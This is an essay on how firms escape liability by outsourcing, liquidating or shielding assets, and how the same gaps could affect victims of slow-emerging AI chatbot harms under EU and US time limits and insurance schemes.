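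That is a very large effect for a single motive, and we can't tell from a count of new firms why people founded them. Van 't Veld and colleagues offer another explanation, that small companies can undercut large ones because they can't lose more than they own. Suppose a plant has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 million of harm. A large company that can pay in full expects a cost of $100,000 a year for each plant. A company whose only asset is one plant worth $2 million expects a cost of only $20,000, so it can undercut the large company by $80,000. Stricter liability would then attract small firms even if every large one kept its hazardous work.

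They treat this as adding to the original explanation, not replacing it. In *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*, Barney, Edwards and Ringleb had found more direct evidence that firms facing such claims kept fewer stages of production in-house.

Liability can still favour large companies if they are much better at preventing accidents. In the model, it is certain to favour them if a firm twice the size, spending the same amount on safety per unit of output, has at most half the accident rate per unit. Some AI safety work may come close to meeting this condition, because one team can test a model that serves millions of customers.

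Brooks gives a reason for rich companies to keep dangerous work in-house. A supplier that cannot pay in full for an accident takes less care, and a court may make the company that hired it pay the rest. In Brooks's example, an accident does 1,000 of damage and the supplier owns 500. Hiring the supplier is worthwhile only if the company's chance of having to pay the rest is below 70%. If the damage doubles to 2,000, that threshold falls to about 57%, so greater potential harm can make outsourcing less attractive.

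Oil shipping provides some support. After the 1989 Exxon Valdez spill, Congress and several states greatly increased liability for oil pollution, and many observers expected the major oil companies to leave shipping to owners with few assets. Brooks found that the major companies carried more of their own crude oil in US waters than before. Independent shipowners may have behaved differently. Van ’t Veld and colleagues cite figures showing that single-ship companies' share of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States rose from 29.6% in 1980 to 45.5% in 1991. But Congress did not pass the law until 1990, so much of that rise may have come earlier.

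Studies of chemical spills are similarly mixed. Alberini and Austin (1999), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, found signs that, in states with strict liability, large firms were handing risky processes to smaller ones, and called the tendency widespread. The published version more cautiously reports that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but that their number had not necessarily grown.

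Alberini and Austin describe a case that began in 1973, when Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned by two former Allied employees. Allied supplied the raw materials and bought the finished pesticide. Dust covered the plant's floor, and fumes from it sometimes stopped traffic nearby. The Environmental Protection Agency fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but by then the company was worth $32, and it never paid.

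The firmest evidence concerns parent companies and the subsidiaries they already own. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to make a parent pay to clean up an insolvent subsidiary's pollution. The ruling changed the law only in parts of the country where courts did not already protect parents. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) uses this difference to compare plants, including plants with the same parent. Where parents gained protection, toxic releases to the ground rose by 5% to 9% over the next five years. Changes to production processes that reduce pollution fell by 15% to 17%, while output hardly changed. The increase in releases was concentrated in the subsidiaries least able to pay. These results show that parents allow more pollution when somebody else will bear the cost. They do not show that liability leads to the creation of small companies.

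Mason and Swanson (1996) explain in *Long-term Liability and the Choice of Liquidation* that owners can also close a company before the harm appears. Suppose the owners would receive $100 million by closing today. If they carry on, the business is worth $150 million, but later claims have a 40% chance of taking all of it. Carrying on is worth $90 million on average, so they do better to close. If the business were worth $300 million at the same risk, carrying on would be worth $180 million on average, and they would stay open. The legal scholar Mark Roe, whom Mason and Swanson cite, thought that the managers of modern corporations would rarely choose to liquidate.

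### Whether AI companies could do the same

An AI developer could license its model to a small company that sells the companion chatbot or medical adviser. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an openly available American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local firm is the obvious defendant. It is unsettled whether the American developer would also be liable.

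By Brooks's reasoning, this arrangement appeals to a rich developer only while courts are unlikely to make it pay for harm the smaller company causes. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* predicts that injured people will pursue a model's developer whenever the company that deployed the model has little money, just as the families who sued Character.AI also sued Google. If such claims succeed, developers will have a reason to check how their customers use their models. If they fail, an insurance duty that applies only to the largest developers will leave out the companies most likely to disappear.

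Renting a model is much cheaper than training one, so the large number of small companies now building on other firms' models is not evidence that anyone is evading liability. Whatever the motive, the arrangement leaves the same gap in compensation for victims.

A developer can also put its assets out of reach without creating another company. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) describes a taxi owner with a licence worth $300 and income of $200 who injures someone, causing $1,000 of harm. If a lender has first claim on the licence, the victim can collect only $200 instead of $500. If the owner has also borrowed against the income and spent the money, the victim gets nothing. A developer that rents its computers, or has pledged them to lenders, could leave victims in a similar position.

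If victims were paid before lenders, lenders would charge more interest, leaving the owner with less to lose in an accident and so less reason to prevent one. Che and Spier would instead pay lenders first up to a fixed limit, then victims, then lenders for any debt above the limit. But their model does not include a long delay, and changing the order of payment in bankruptcy does not help someone who falls ill after the court has paid out all the money.

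### Tracing an injury to an AI system

Mesothelioma is rare in people who have not breathed asbestos, and polluted water below a mine can usually be traced to the mine. But anxiety or loneliness in a young adult has many possible causes. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 teenagers would develop a disorder anyway, and 130 of every 1,000 heavy users of a chatbot develop it. The chatbot caused about 30 of those 130 cases, or 23%, but nobody can tell which 30. Cancers caused by radiation present the same problem.

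If an exposure multiplies the rate of an illness by R, it accounts for (R − 1)/R of the cases among exposed people. The exposure is the more likely cause of a case only when this share is more than one half, which requires R to be greater than 2. In the example R is 1.3, so all 130 claims could fail without other evidence. Asbestos posed a version of this problem with lung cancer, which smoking also causes.

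A person may also have used several companies' systems, which makes it hard to tell whose system caused the harm. US courts faced this problem with DES, a drug prescribed to pregnant women that caused cancer in some of their daughters years later. Many daughters could not find out which manufacturer had made the pills. California's Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that they could collect from manufacturers according to each one's share of the market, and the memo on mandatory insurance suggests this as a model for AI.

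Suppose a court awarded $100,000 against three chatbot developers with market shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. If each owed only its own share and the one with 30% had closed, the victim would receive $70,000. Market share would also be a poor guide to blame, because one chatbot may be much more harmful than another, whereas the pills were essentially identical.

Tran sorts risks by how complex they are and how long a response takes. Private insurers do best with simple risks that have identifiable victims and losses. A slow, diffuse injury with causes in several countries is at the opposite extreme, alongside environmental decline. Neither insurers nor governments have a good record with risks of this kind.

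Digital records could make AI harm easier to prove than asbestos disease. A worker had to remember whose insulation he had handled 30 years earlier, while a chat log can show what a system wrote, to whom and when. Such a log might raise one person's claim above the 23% in the example, but only if somebody keeps it. The EU's AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, once those duties apply, and requires developers to keep technical documents for ten years. Investigators might also need a working copy of the old model to test how it behaved.

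### Pricing a risk that has no history

Insurers have no claims history for slow AI harm, and the memo warns that crude premiums would make careful developers pay part of the costs of careless ones. Compulsory insurance could also change the law it depends on, because courts may recognise new duties or accept weaker proof when they know someone can pay. That would help victims, but an insurer could then owe money for a kind of claim that did not exist when it set the premium.

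One model can also serve thousands of businesses. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 of them, each with a 1% chance of a $100,000 claim. If the claims are unrelated, the insurer expects about 100 claims, costing $10 million, and will very rarely see more than 130. If a single fault in a shared model causes all the claims, there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 10,000. The average cost is still $10 million, but the insurer needs access to $1 billion to pay every claim if the fault occurs.

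Alphabet could pay that $1 billion from a few days' profit, so the comparison with mines is too pessimistic when harm is traced to a company that profitable within a few years. The comparison fits better when the seller is small or the harm takes much longer to trace.

### When a claim expires

Two legal deadlines can end a claim. A limitation period usually starts when the injured person learns, or should have learned, of the injury and its cause. An expiry period, which US lawyers call a statute of repose, starts when the company sells the product, even if the victim does not yet know of the injury.

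The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It sets two time limits on claims. An injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The right to compensation also expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the symptoms of an injury are slow to emerge, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

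In the example used to test the proposals, a company releases a chatbot in January 2027 and researchers identify an injury in 2042. The ten-year limit would have passed in 2037, but the 25-year limit runs until January 2052. The longer limit should apply if the symptoms took 15 years to appear. But if a child was visibly distressed in 2028 and only the cause remained unknown, the injury was not slow to emerge, and the claim may have expired in 2037. Even 25 years would have been too short for many asbestos victims, whose disease can take more than 40 years to appear.

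A major change to a product starts a new ten-year period for the changed version, which may help users of frequently updated software. Developers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while they controlled the product. This defence could defeat the claims that surface late, although countries may remove it.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It does not cover money that an AI agent loses for its user (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026), and it would not help somewhom a biased system rejected for a job. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to sue over some of those harms, but the European Commission withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European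 Parliament, about the gaps this left. The parliament's centrist parties disagreed in October 2026 over whether to revive such rules (Stanciuc, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026).

A valid claim is worth little if the developer has closed. The directive does not require developers to carry insurance. It allows but does not require countries to set up compensation schemes for victims of companies that have become insolvent or ceased to exist.

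US time limits for lawsuits differ by state. Limitation periods for injuries are often two or three years, many states count from discovery, and the period usually pauses while the victim is a child. Some states also apply statutes of repose to products, and these are harsher because they do not always pause for childhood. A child who used the chatbot at age ten in 2027 would turn 18 in 2035, and a 12-year statute of repose could end the right to sue in 2039, three years before anyone identified the injury.

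This has already happened with pollution. In 2009 residents near Asheville, North Carolina, learned that industrial solvents had contaminated their wells. The electronics company they blamed had sold its site in 1987, and the state had a ten-year statute of repose. Federal law delays the start of state limitation periods in pollution cases until people discover the harm, but the US Supreme Court ruled in *CTS Corp. v. Waldburger* (2014) that the law does not override statutes of repose.

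Legislatures can make exceptions, as Tennessee does by exempting asbestos claims from its ten-year limit on product cases. A legislature would have to pass an exception for slow AI injuries before the claims expired, and therefore probably before anyone had proved the injuries. One argument for keeping a firm end date is that an insurer that knows its liability ends in year 12 can release its reserves and charge less. Black lung insurers, by contrast, complained that miners could refile claims indefinitely.

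It is also unclear which US claims these product limits would cover. If courts accept the argument from the Character.AI lawsuits that a chatbot is a product, a product statute of repose may apply to claims about chatbots. Courts would then have to decide when a company "sold" a subscription service that it changed every month.

### The US debate over existing law

The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks consider liability law more effective. President Trump has said that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand. On October 9, 2026, after Anthropic disclosed a security breach, the president's AI task force told developers to report incidents immediately and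 remedy "any and all harm", but did not say what would happen if they refused.

Liability law has an advantage over bonds for harm that nobody foresaw, because a court can measure the harm after it occurs. A regulator who sets a bond must guess what will go wrong, and the mine cases show how poor those guesses can be.

But there are few precedents on how careful an AI developer must be. Legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may not be strong enough. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, said it was unsettled whether developers must secure their models against contributing to harm or whether users share the responsibility. The task force's demand for immediate reports also works better for a break-in than for an injury that takes 15 years to notice.

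Clearer precedents would not solve the problem of companies that close before they are held liable. Mason and Swanson criticise earlier writers for proposing changes to liability law as the solution, since owners were exploiting the fact that liability comes after the harm. Oil producers in Texas already had a legal duty to plug their wells, but companies that closed abandoned far fewer wells once the state required bonds.
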